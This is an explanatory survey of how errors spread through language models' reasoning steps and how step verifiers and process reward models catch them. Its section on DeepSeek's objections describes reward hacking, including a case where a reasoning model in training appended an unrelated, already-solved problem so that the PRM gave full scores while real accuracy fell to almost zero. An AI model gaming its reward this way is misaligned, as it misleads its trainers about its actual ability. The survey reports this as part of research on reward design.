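# Verifying intermediate reasoning steps in language models before they are reused

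## What a reasoning step is and how an error in one spreads

Step verification means checking each step of a language model's intermediate reasoning before the model builds on it. A model that works through a problem in writing produces a series of intermediate results before its answer, and uses each one as input for the next. A mistake in the first line can therefore make the fortieth wrong, even if the reasoning in every line between is valid. The checker, called a *step verifier*, can be a second language model, an ordinary program such as a logic solver, a vote among several attempts, or a small classifier that takes the first model's internal values as input.

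Most of the evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tasks are mostly mathematics, logic and planning, where we can be certain whether a line is right. Much larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, and results from small models may not apply to them.

### From tokens to steps

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary from all the text so far, draws one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that because of this procedure alone, a single mistake can derail whatever follows. The procedure doesn't mark any token as provisional, so a number the model worked out wrongly ten lines ago enters the next computation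 in the same way as a number from the question.

To produce each token, the model also computes *hidden states*, which are long vectors of numbers, one for each token in the text at every layer. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, and the model uses it when computing later tokens. An error therefore remains in both the erroneous words and the vectors computed from them, and a system has to discard both to undo it.

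A *reasoning step* is a short part of this working, usually a line, a sentence or a paragraph, that later working can build on. Experimenters often split the working at blank lines, which is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. A *trace* is all the reasoning from one attempt at a problem, and a *prefix* is the part of a trace up to a given step.

The example throughout is a small arithmetic problem. A school buys 4 boxes of 24 pens, returns a quarter of the pens, and shares the rest equally among 9 classes. How many pens does each class get?

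| Step | Correct trace | Faulty trace | Does the faulty trace's step follow from what came before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens bought | 4 × 24 = 96 | 4 × 24 = 84 | No |
| Pens returned | 96 ÷ 4 = 24 | 84 ÷ 4 = 21 | Yes |
| Pens left | 96 − 24 = 72 | 84 − 21 = 63 | Yes |
| Pens per class | 72 ÷ 9 = 8 | 63 ÷ 9 = 7 | Yes |

The faulty trace contains one error and three pieces of correct arithmetic. Its final answer is a whole number, so there is no unexpected fraction to suggest a mistake. An *outcome check*, which tests only the final answer, would reject the 7 if someone already knew the answer was 8, but it would not show which line to repair.

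### Three things "correct" can mean

By one standard, called *local validity*, a step is correct if it follows from the steps before it. Only the first line of the faulty trace fails this standard. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a chapter of a programming tutorial by a research organisation, builds a verifier that applies it. The verifier prompts a language model to judge whether the latest step is right "assuming that the previous steps are correct". Such a verifier correctly passes 84 − 21 = 63. But if it misses the error that produced 84 in the first line, it can't catch it later, because the other three lines are locally valid.

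A different standard looks forward. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, define the *recoverability* of a prefix as the probability that the model, continuing from there, ends at the right answer. For a question q and a prefix p,

V(q, p) = Pr[the final answer is correct, given q and p].

A prefix is recoverable if this probability is more than negligible. The prefix containing the 84 may well be recoverable, since the question is still at the top of the input and a model can go back to it, redo 4 × 24 and continue from 96. Whether it does so depends on the model, so a line that makes one model fail can leave another's answer unaffected. Recoverability also doesn't always disappear at one identifiable line. Xiong and colleagues estimated the probability for a Qwen3-14B trace by sampling completions and found that it fell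 from about 0.89 to 0.19, with no statistically clear drop at any single paragraph. Process reward models, the subject of the next section, often get their training labels from similar sampling.

A locally valid step can also hurt. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, took partly finished solutions and changed the units of an intermediate result, so that 240 minutes, say, became 14,400 seconds in a problem that asks for hours. The statement remains true. Yet accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and by 33 for the much smaller Ministral 3B. (Part of that may be an artefact of scoring, because some of the questions do not name the unit they want.)

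Finally, an error in a step spreads only if the model uses that step. A model might write 84 and still answer 8 because it worked out the total elsewhere. A verifier that flags the 84 has then found a real error, but a harmless one. Changing a step and checking what happens downstream can show whether the model uses it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and required each answer to begin with a count of the records so far. Without edits, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When Serval edited one past answer to make its count ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and did not correct it. This shows that the model used the written count. Whether models use the steps they write in ordinary prose reasoning is much less settled, and some models do part of the work without words.

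### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, steps succeed or fail independently, and nothing repairs a mistake. Then the probability that all t steps are right is pᵗ. At 99 percent per step, the probability that a hundred steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 99.9 percent per step, it is about 0.90.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate s:

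H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s = 0.5, p = 0.99 allows 69 steps and p = 0.999 allows 693. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task about ten times longer, which is the basic reason checking steps looks attractive.

The same multiplication can make a verifier seem unreliable by giving a correct solution a very low score. Ought's tutorial runs its verifier on a four-step solution to a problem about sharing cookies, in which every step is right. The model assigns the steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, and their product is 0.18. Multiplying them treats the four judgements as independent, even though the same model made them all about the same problem.

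Independence is a simplification for the reasoner as well. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, had a stronger model label each segment in the competition-maths traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with people checking the labels. More than 85 percent of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30 percent of the trace, and 43.5 percent of the traces in this analysis contained exactly one invalid segment. After the slip the model went on in coherent prose from the wrong premise, often for a long time. (Some of the crowding at the front must come from this. When a failed trace keeps growing after its error, the error ends up early as a share of the whole.)

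Error rates also differ by kind of work. In Serval's ledger the counting had no errors, but the model's error rate in spotting repeated records rose from about 0.002 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. A wrong statement also tends to contradict much of what should follow it, as the 84 does with 24, 72 and 8. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that, for questions about images, the first faulty statement contradicts the true values of 58 to 81 percent of later checked statements, depending on the dataset.

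### Errors that breed errors

The independence assumption fails more worryingly if a mistake in the text makes new mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this directly with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. On each turn, it is given one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the total without showing its working. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

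A turn counts as correct if the *change* from the previous total is right, even if the previous total was wrong. The score therefore measures local validity, and the step from 84 to 63 in the faulty pens trace would still count as correct. When accuracy falls on this measure, the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

Accuracy fell over successive turns. This could be because long inputs are hard, or because the model's earlier errors in the input lead it to make more. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any loss must come from length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because a system trained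 to produce likely continuations will continue a history full of errors with more errors.

In models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3), the length problem nearly disappeared at 100 turns, but accuracy still dropped as the history contained more errors. *Thinking mode*, in which a model writes a reasoning trace before each answer, removed this effect. With Qwen3 models in this mode, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

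Why thinking helps is uncertain. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim more at success and less at plausible continuation. It may also help that each turn starts with a fresh trace, since the software strips old thinking out of the input. In the traces that Sinha and colleagues read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. If the fresh trace is the main reason, the benefit may not extend to errors within the current trace. The experiment planted errors in old answers, so it did not test what happens when the first line of the current trace is wrong.

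Remedies that took fewer resources worked less well. Telling the model to recheck its total each turn helped Gemma 3 until it ran out of input window, while Qwen3 in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the recheck itself. Showing the model only its last few turns helped a good deal, though this works because a running total contains everything needed for the next turn. Serval found that placing a reminder of the true count before every message put the model back on track within two steps, but the reminder came from a program that already had the count.

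The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues accept that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also reviewed annotated failures of language-model agents by hand and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20 to 48 percent of them, depending on the benchmark. This estimate is loose because which step of an agent's work was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

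### Planted errors, and models that recover

Several studies from 2026 plant an error in the reasoning itself. *Fragile Thoughts* uses a problem much like the pens problem, about a boy who collects buttons. The planted line is 42 + 14 = 54, though the correct sum is 56. GPT-4o-mini halves the 54 without comment and answers 27 instead of 28. Over 100 such school problems, one wrong equation lowered Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80 percent to 22 and Gemma 3 4B's from 95 to 39. The large models lost 8 points or fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash labeled a planted $89 a typo and replaced it with the correct $33.

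In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models' own traces rather than putting faulty working in the prompt. They cut each trace at one of five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through, inserted text, and let the same model continue eight times. The inserted text was a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, the opening of reasoning on an unrelated topic, a paragraph of Wikipedia, random characters, a step by a different model, or a paraphrase of everything so far. A model passed if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer.

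The models mostly passed, at rates close to 100 percent. Early insertions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) recovered worst. The pass rate also depended heavily on which model continued the trace. When the 32-billion-parameter QwQ took over the smallest model's interrupted traces, it passed 97 percent of the time, while the smallest model passed only 67 percent of the time on QwQ's.

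After a wrong step was inserted, the remaining reasoning grew by 9 to 32 percent for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much, but it did so after harmless insertions too. Inserting a paragraph of Wikipedia added between 53 and 665 percent. After an insertion, the models expressed doubt more often, with words such as "Wait", but returned to their normal level within about five sentences. Paraphrasing, which removed the hedges and kept the content, lowered accuracy the most consistently of all seven insertions. So expressing doubt seems to help somewhat, although adding "Wait" by hand after a wrong step raised the pass rate by less than a percentage point.

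There are two reasons to discount the high pass rates somewhat. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved. The planted errors may also have been weaker than labeled, since the example they print of a wrong step is a correct restatement of the problem.

Models recover less often in harsher tests. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) also used only solved problems, in this case maths problems that all 15 of their open models solved every time. But they inserted a fifth of a reasoning trace that the same model had written for another question. The models recovered in 74.9 percent of cases on average. Benchmark scores did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at maths, recovered 33 percent of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98 percent of the time. Irrelevant reasoning is not quite the same as a wrong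 step, so this test measures an ability related to recovering from errors.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose problems that strong open models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. They gave the model one or two complete wrong solutions and told it to verify them first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percent. GPT-5 barely changed on one set of competition problems (88.8 to 88.1 percent), whereas GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 to 18 percent. All of these are reasoning models, so thinking before answering does not reliably prevent the drop. Labelling the wrong solution as wrong did not remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the models' new attempts still resembled the rejected one.

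These findings are compatible. A capable model usually recovers from one bad line in a problem it can solve easily, but it has much more trouble with a long stretch of bad text, or with any bad text in a problem it can barely solve.

### What to do about a bad step

The simplest response is to *reject and resample*, which means deleting the line with the 84 and drawing another from the unchanged prefix. This makes sense if most candidate steps are good. Xiong and colleagues looked at 27 possible next steps from one shared prefix and found a median recoverability of 0.94, with only two candidates at 0.5 or below. They then trained a small add-on that lets the reasoning model accept or reject its own steps. Across three models and five sets of competition problems, average accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.1 points, using 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. *Contextual Drag* gives another reason to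 delete the line instead of leaving it in place with a warning.

Often the error is noticed only later, at the 63 or the 7. The system then has to *roll back* to an earlier point, and it may add feedback about what went wrong. Jeon and colleagues sampled continuations from successive prefixes of failed traces and found that in some traces the success rate starts high and then drops sharply, so the trace has to be cut before the drop. An instruction changed the model's course when it was sent as a new message from the user, but made almost no difference when it was inserted into the model's own reasoning. With cuts chosen by a small trained network, average accuracy over four models and six benchmarks rose from 37.1 to 55.3 percent. The instruction was to resolve the problem concisely, and there was a fixed limit on length, so some of the gain may come from traces that now finish within the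 limit.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) compares different amounts of memory after a rollback: wiping the failed branch entirely, leaving the model's backtrack command in view, or replacing the branch with a short note on why it failed. In the pens example, the note might be "4 × 24 is not 84". In *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, about half of first retries after a correctly detected error produced a correct continuation. If retries are independent, three of them would leave 0.49³, or about 12 percent, of these errors unrepaired.

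A system can also *stop* and either return no answer or hand the problem to a person. Zhu and colleagues' method includes a mild form of this. Late in a long trace, the system ends the reasoning when the model is about to write a word like "Wait". Given what von Recum and colleagues found about doubt, this amounts to assuming that late second thoughts seldom help.

Sometimes the best response to an error is to wait. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents resolved 725 of them unaided, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the error. A supervisor that stepped in at every error would have interrupted a recovery about half the time.

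### Measuring a verifier

All of these responses depend on how reliable the verifier's flags are. If 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a verifier that catches 80 percent of the wrong steps and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the correct ones will flag 40 wrong steps and 95 correct ones.

| | Wrong steps (50) | Correct steps (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 |

The verifier flags 135 steps, but only 40 of those, about 30 percent, are wrong, and it misses another ten errors. Although the verifier is not especially bad, most of its flags are mistaken because correct steps are so common that the tenth it wrongly flags outnumber the errors it catches.

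Most verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks the threshold above which a step counts as suspect. *AUROC* summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that the verifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The verifier in the table, treated as one that can only flag or pass, has an AUROC of 0.85. Its AUROC would still be 0.85 if 500 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, although 89 percent of its flags would then be correct.

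*PR-AUC* does reflect that difference. It combines, again over all thresholds, the share of flagged steps that are wrong (precision) with the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags (recall). Random guessing scores about the same as the error rate, here 0.05, so a PR-AUC of 0.4 is respectable when errors are rare but worse than guessing when half the steps are wrong. PR-AUC figures from datasets with different error rates are not comparable.

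Whether 95 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag ends the attempt, a correct trace of 20 steps has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of passing, assuming that the alarms are independent. If a flag only causes the step to be drawn again, the error rate among passed steps is 10 in 865, down from 50 in 1,000 without the verifier. The chance of 20 correct steps in a row then rises from 36 to 79 percent, and the model has to draw about 16 percent more steps. This calculation assumes that a second draw is no more likely to be wrong than the first, but a model that gets 4 × 24 wrong may well write 84 again.

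## A second model that scores each step: process reward models

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of another model's written reasoning. In the pens question, a good PRM scores the line 4 × 24 = 84 near 0 and the line 4 × 24 = 96 near 1. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where the scores can be used to train the reasoning model. The scores can also help to choose among finished traces or to decide which unfinished trace to continue. Researchers usually compare PRMs with *outcome reward models* (ORMs), which learn only from whether final answers were right and give one score to a whole trace.

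### Human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

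When a PRM helped choose among 96 solutions per problem, 14.1 percent of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8 percent with an ORM. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5 percent contained a faulty step with the PRM and 4.4 percent with the ORM, a difference well within the noise. With a plain majority vote, 11.4 percent did. The ORM had therefore learned something close to step checking from final answers alone, and its predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it might be specific to GSM8K.

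*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) moved to MATH, a set of competition problems, and to models built from GPT-4. Paid labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers mostly read solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in them. In a smaller simulated version of the experiment, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

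The PRM then picked one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and 78.2 percent of its picks were right. It beat both the ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number of samples increased. Because the two reward models had been trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. The models trained on step labels again did better. Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier near-tie on GSM8K to the small number of step labels in that study.

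### From a label to a score

A PRM learns to predict, at the end of each step, a single token that stands for "correct" or "incorrect". If yᵢ is the label of step i (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and rᵢ is the probability that the PRM gives to "correct", training reduces the loss

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)].

The 84 line adds 2.3 to this sum if the PRM gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the PRM gives it a probability of 0.1.

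The PRM scores a finished trace by processing the text once, without generating anything. Many implementations insert a marker after each step and compute the step's score as the probability of "Yes" at the marker divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Some PRMs also estimate how far to trust each score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a second output, κ, that is large when the score μ is dependable, and lowers the score accordingly:

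s = μ − 0.5 √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

A score of 0.8 becomes 0.70 if κ is 3 and 0.78 if κ is 99. Step scores can also come from a reward model trained without step labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges each step by how much the reward changes between the end of the previous step and the end of that step.

The meaning of a score after the first error depends on how the training data was labeled. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that labels should apply to prefixes rather than single steps, because later steps inherit an error and it is then unclear what would make them correct. Under this convention, 84 − 21 = 63 gets the label 0 even though the subtraction is valid. Uesato and colleagues labeled their data this way. Most solutions in PRM800K have no labels after the first error, so a PRM trained on it learns little about how to score such steps. It can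 locate a first error, but its later scores don't reliably show which of the remaining steps need repair.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. Starting from a prefix p that ends in the step to be labeled, a model called the completer writes K completions, or *rollouts*. A program compares their answers with the known one. The label is the share that end correctly:

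label(p) = (number of the K completions with the correct answer) / K.

This estimates the prefix's recoverability, V(q, p), for that completer. A "hard" variant gives the label 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per prefix from a 7-billion-parameter model, labeled about 440,000 solutions, and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

Rollout labels and human labels can disagree about the faulty pens trace. A person marks 4 × 24 = 84 as wrong. But if three of the completer's eight completions recover and answer 8, the rollout label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, the same as for a perfect step. A weak completer can cause the opposite disagreement. Suppose it reaches the right answer only one time in five from the correct line 96 − 24 = 72. All eight completions then fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, and in that case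 the correct line gets a 0.

More completions reduce the second kind of error but, with hard labels, increase the first. If the completer recovers from the 84 one time in ten, the chance of at least one success is 34 percent with four completions, 57 percent with eight and over 99 percent with 64. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels from their largest completer were 86 percent accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. The share-based label doesn't have this problem, but it converges on recoverability, which is not what the human labeler judged.

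The disagreement should grow as models improve. When von Recum and colleagues interrupted reasoning models and planted a wrong step, the models nearly always still reached the right answer, at least on problems they could already solve. If such a model were the completer, it would give most wrong steps a label near 1. Consistent with this, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that rollout-based scores hardly separate correct steps from incorrect ones. *Athena* (2025) keeps only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree, which should remove many doubtful labels but also some informative ones.

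Rollout labels also count a solution as a success when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set described below, experts checked solutions with correct final answers and found a faulty step in 3.5 percent of those to GSM8K problems, 18.8 percent for MATH, and 51.8 percent for Omni-MATH, a collection of very hard competition problems.

### Combining the scores

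To compare traces, a system has to reduce each trace's step scores to one number. The table shows invented scores for three attempts at the pens problem. Traces B and C get the multiplication wrong.

| Trace | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 |
| B | 0.30, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 7 |
| C | 0.35, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 7 |

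The mean favours trace B, because three high scores for valid arithmetic outweigh the low score for the error. The minimum favours trace A. The minimum is usually more sensible when every line depends on the ones before it, and Wang and colleagues use it. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores instead, as Ought's tutorial does. The product also favours A here (0.41, against 0.28 and 0.24), but it penalises long traces. The choice made little difference in their results, with 78.2 percent of problems solved using the product and 77.6 percent using the minimum.

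*Best-of-N* means sampling N complete traces and keeping the one with the highest score. With N = 3 and each trace scored by its lowest step score, the system keeps trace A and answers 8, while a majority vote would answer 7. A compromise is to add up the scores of the traces that reach each answer, which gives 0.75 for 8 and 0.65 for 7.

Wang and colleagues applied best-of-256 to DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K it reached 93.3 percent with their PRM and 88.2 percent with majority voting, but on MATH the scores were much closer, at 47.0 and 45.4 percent. When a small PRM judged the solutions of a much larger model, the results were worse than with majority voting.

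Best-of-N checks steps, but it doesn't check them before the model reuses them. By the time the PRM scores the 84, the model has already written the 21, the 63 and the 7. *Beam search* applies the scores earlier, by keeping the few best partial traces at each step and extending only those. Suppose the system keeps two. After the first step the candidates are 4 × 24 = 96 (score 0.80), 4 × 24 = 84 (0.30) and 24 ÷ 4 = 6 (0.05), so the first two survive. The model then writes two continuations of each:

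| Partial trace | Score of newest step | Lowest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 96, then 96 ÷ 4 = 24 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 96, then 96 − 96 ÷ 4 = 72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 84, then 84 ÷ 4 = 21 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 84, then 84 − 84 ÷ 4 = 63 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

If the search ranks candidates by their lowest score so far, both survivors descend from the 96 and the error is gone after two steps. Both descend from the 84 if it ranks them by the score of the newest step alone. A PRM that measures only local validity can therefore lead a search towards an error if the system ignores earlier scores.

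Beam search can permanently discard a good branch because of one false alarm. This may be why final-answer errors rose by 1 to 2 percent in early experiments by Uesato and colleagues when a reward model chose after each step instead of among complete solutions. Beam search is still used, including outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps the three best-scored paths while a model reasons toward a test that will reveal a software bug.

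### PRMs that justify their verdicts

The PRMs described so far return a number with no explanation. A *generative* PRM writes out a check before giving a verdict. For instance, it might write that 4 × 20 is 80 and 4 × 4 is 16, so the total is 96, not 84. This lets the PRM do some calculation first and lets a person read the reasons, but it requires many more tokens.

Training a PRM to justify its verdicts requires examples of good justifications. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produced them in *ScalePRM* without human labels or known answers. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked every solution step by step 16 times, giving its reasons. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the researchers randomly picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step,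 then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM to write checks like these.

Rahman and colleagues also labeled 788 steps themselves, without looking at the automatic labels. A single check matched their labels on 76 percent of steps, and the vote among 16 checks matched on 89 percent. If the checks made independent mistakes, the vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that many of the checker's mistakes are systematic, so adding more checks would not remove them, though some of the disagreements may be the researchers' own errors.

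Voting even produced slightly better training data than a single check by a model that was given the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that having the answer biases the checker, which then passes flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and rejects sound steps in solutions with a wrong one. Some substitutes for human labels work less well. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels was very poor at locating errors.

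The ScalePRM model was better at finding errors when it gave only verdicts, scoring 67.5 on ProcessBench, than when it also wrote out reasons, scoring 65.7. But the version with reasons was the better reward for training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The trained model averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks with that version, 44.1 percent with the verdict-only version, and 43.9 percent when the reward came from checking its answers against known ones.

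### Scores on ProcessBench

ProcessBench is the standard test of whether a model can find the first wrong step. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, written by 12 language models and annotated by experts. The model under test must name the earliest faulty step or report that there is none. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and c its accuracy on solutions without one, the score is

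F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

This is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, not the more common F1 of precision and recall. A PRM that passes every step has c = 100 percent and a = 0, so it scores 0.

The most recent results are from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026). The table combines them with those of Rahman and colleagues, and with a result for a larger PRM from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. Each score is the average over the four problem sets.

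| Model | Parameters | Year | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 7 billion | 2023 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math trained on PRM800K | 7 billion | 2024 | 56.5 |
| ScalePRM (verdicts only) | 14 billion | 2025 | 67.5 |
| GenPRM | 7 billion | 2025 | 74.3 |
| GPRM | 4 billion | 2026 | 74.3 |
| GPRM | 14 billion | 2026 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | 2025 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | not published | 2024 | 61.9 |
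| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | not published | 2024 | 87.9 |

PRMs of a given size have improved a lot since 2023. Still, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 with no special training for the task, scores well above every PRM in the table. Reasoning models have become much stronger since then, so the main reason to use a small dedicated PRM now is that it costs less to run.

The averages don't show how often a PRM rejects correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the 14-billion-parameter GPRM finds the first error in 72.5 percent of faulty solutions and passes 78.3 percent of correct ones, so it rejects more than one correct solution in five.

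A PRM that scores low on ProcessBench can still be useful for picking answers. Math-Shepherd's method gave good results in best-of-256, yet the 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd PRM is near the bottom on ProcessBench. To pick an answer, a PRM only has to rank a good trace above the bad ones, which it can do without locating the errors. Repairing a trace or deciding what to reuse depends on where the error is, so ProcessBench is the better guide for those tasks.

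### DeepSeek's objections

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning on final answers. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts". The verdict carried some weight because DeepSeek researchers had co-written Math-Shepherd. The report gives three reasons. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. Third, using a PRM as a reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model in training learns to raise its score without reasoning better, and retraining the PRM then takes more resources. DeepSeek adds that these failures do not mean the approach cannot work.

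The reward-hacking objection is about training a model on PRM scores. It applies less when a PRM only checks the traces of a fixed model, which cannot adapt to the checker. Best-of-N sampling still creates some of the same pressure, since a large enough sample will include wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. On the easiest MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues saw their ORM get slightly worse as the number of samples grew, but not their PRM. The example of reward hacking that DeepSeek documents in detail also involves a model that rates helpfulness, not a PRM.

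Rahman and colleagues did observe it with PRMs. Their reasoning model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The PRM gave these outputs full scores, while accuracy on real tests fell to almost zero. Strict output-format rules stopped this, and the gains reported above came from training under those rules. "Inevitably" therefore looks too strong, although a later section describes PRMs failing under stronger pressure.

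Steps are harder to define in long traces. Reasoning models try an approach, abandon it and come back, and it is unclear whether a line in an abandoned attempt is an error. PRMs trained on tidy solutions tend to penalise such attempts. To address this, *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) combines step scores with a score for the whole trace, which reflects whether a model can solve the problem by following the trace's general strategy.

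For each step, GPRM receives the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and also all the later steps. It then analyzes, under four headings, whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make sensible use of it, whether it helps answer the question, and whether it is valid in itself. Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6 percent of cases without the later steps and in 15.7 percent with them.

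That is a substantial improvement, but it makes it harder to check a step before the model builds on it. To check a step as soon as the model writes it, the system must first let the model complete the trace and then run the PRM on the result. Zhang and colleagues do this in a step-by-step search with eight candidates and report a 5.6-point gain in accuracy. Finished traces don't require this extra work.

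Evidence from outside mathematics supports DeepSeek's doubts about judging single steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that answer questions by searching documents, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, and compares those labels with the judgements of a stronger model. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Agreement on reasoning steps was low partly because the criterion was whether the step provided new useful information, which is vaguer than whether a calculation is correct.

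Automatic labels are more accurate when the criterion is more clearly defined. In the work on software tests, people corrected 46 of 450 labels, about 10 percent. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) avoids much of the labeling problem by generating its training data from planning problems, whose formal rules determine whether a step is allowed.

### Do PRMs work beyond their training data?

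PRMs trained on mathematics have often transferred poorly, even to other math problems. Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM from 2024, scores 70.8 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench but 21.0 on Omni-MATH. This gap is much smaller in the newer PRMs. ScalePRM scores 72.0 on GSM8K and 65.7 on Omni-MATH, and the 14-billion-parameter GPRM scores about the same on both (74.7 and 75.3).

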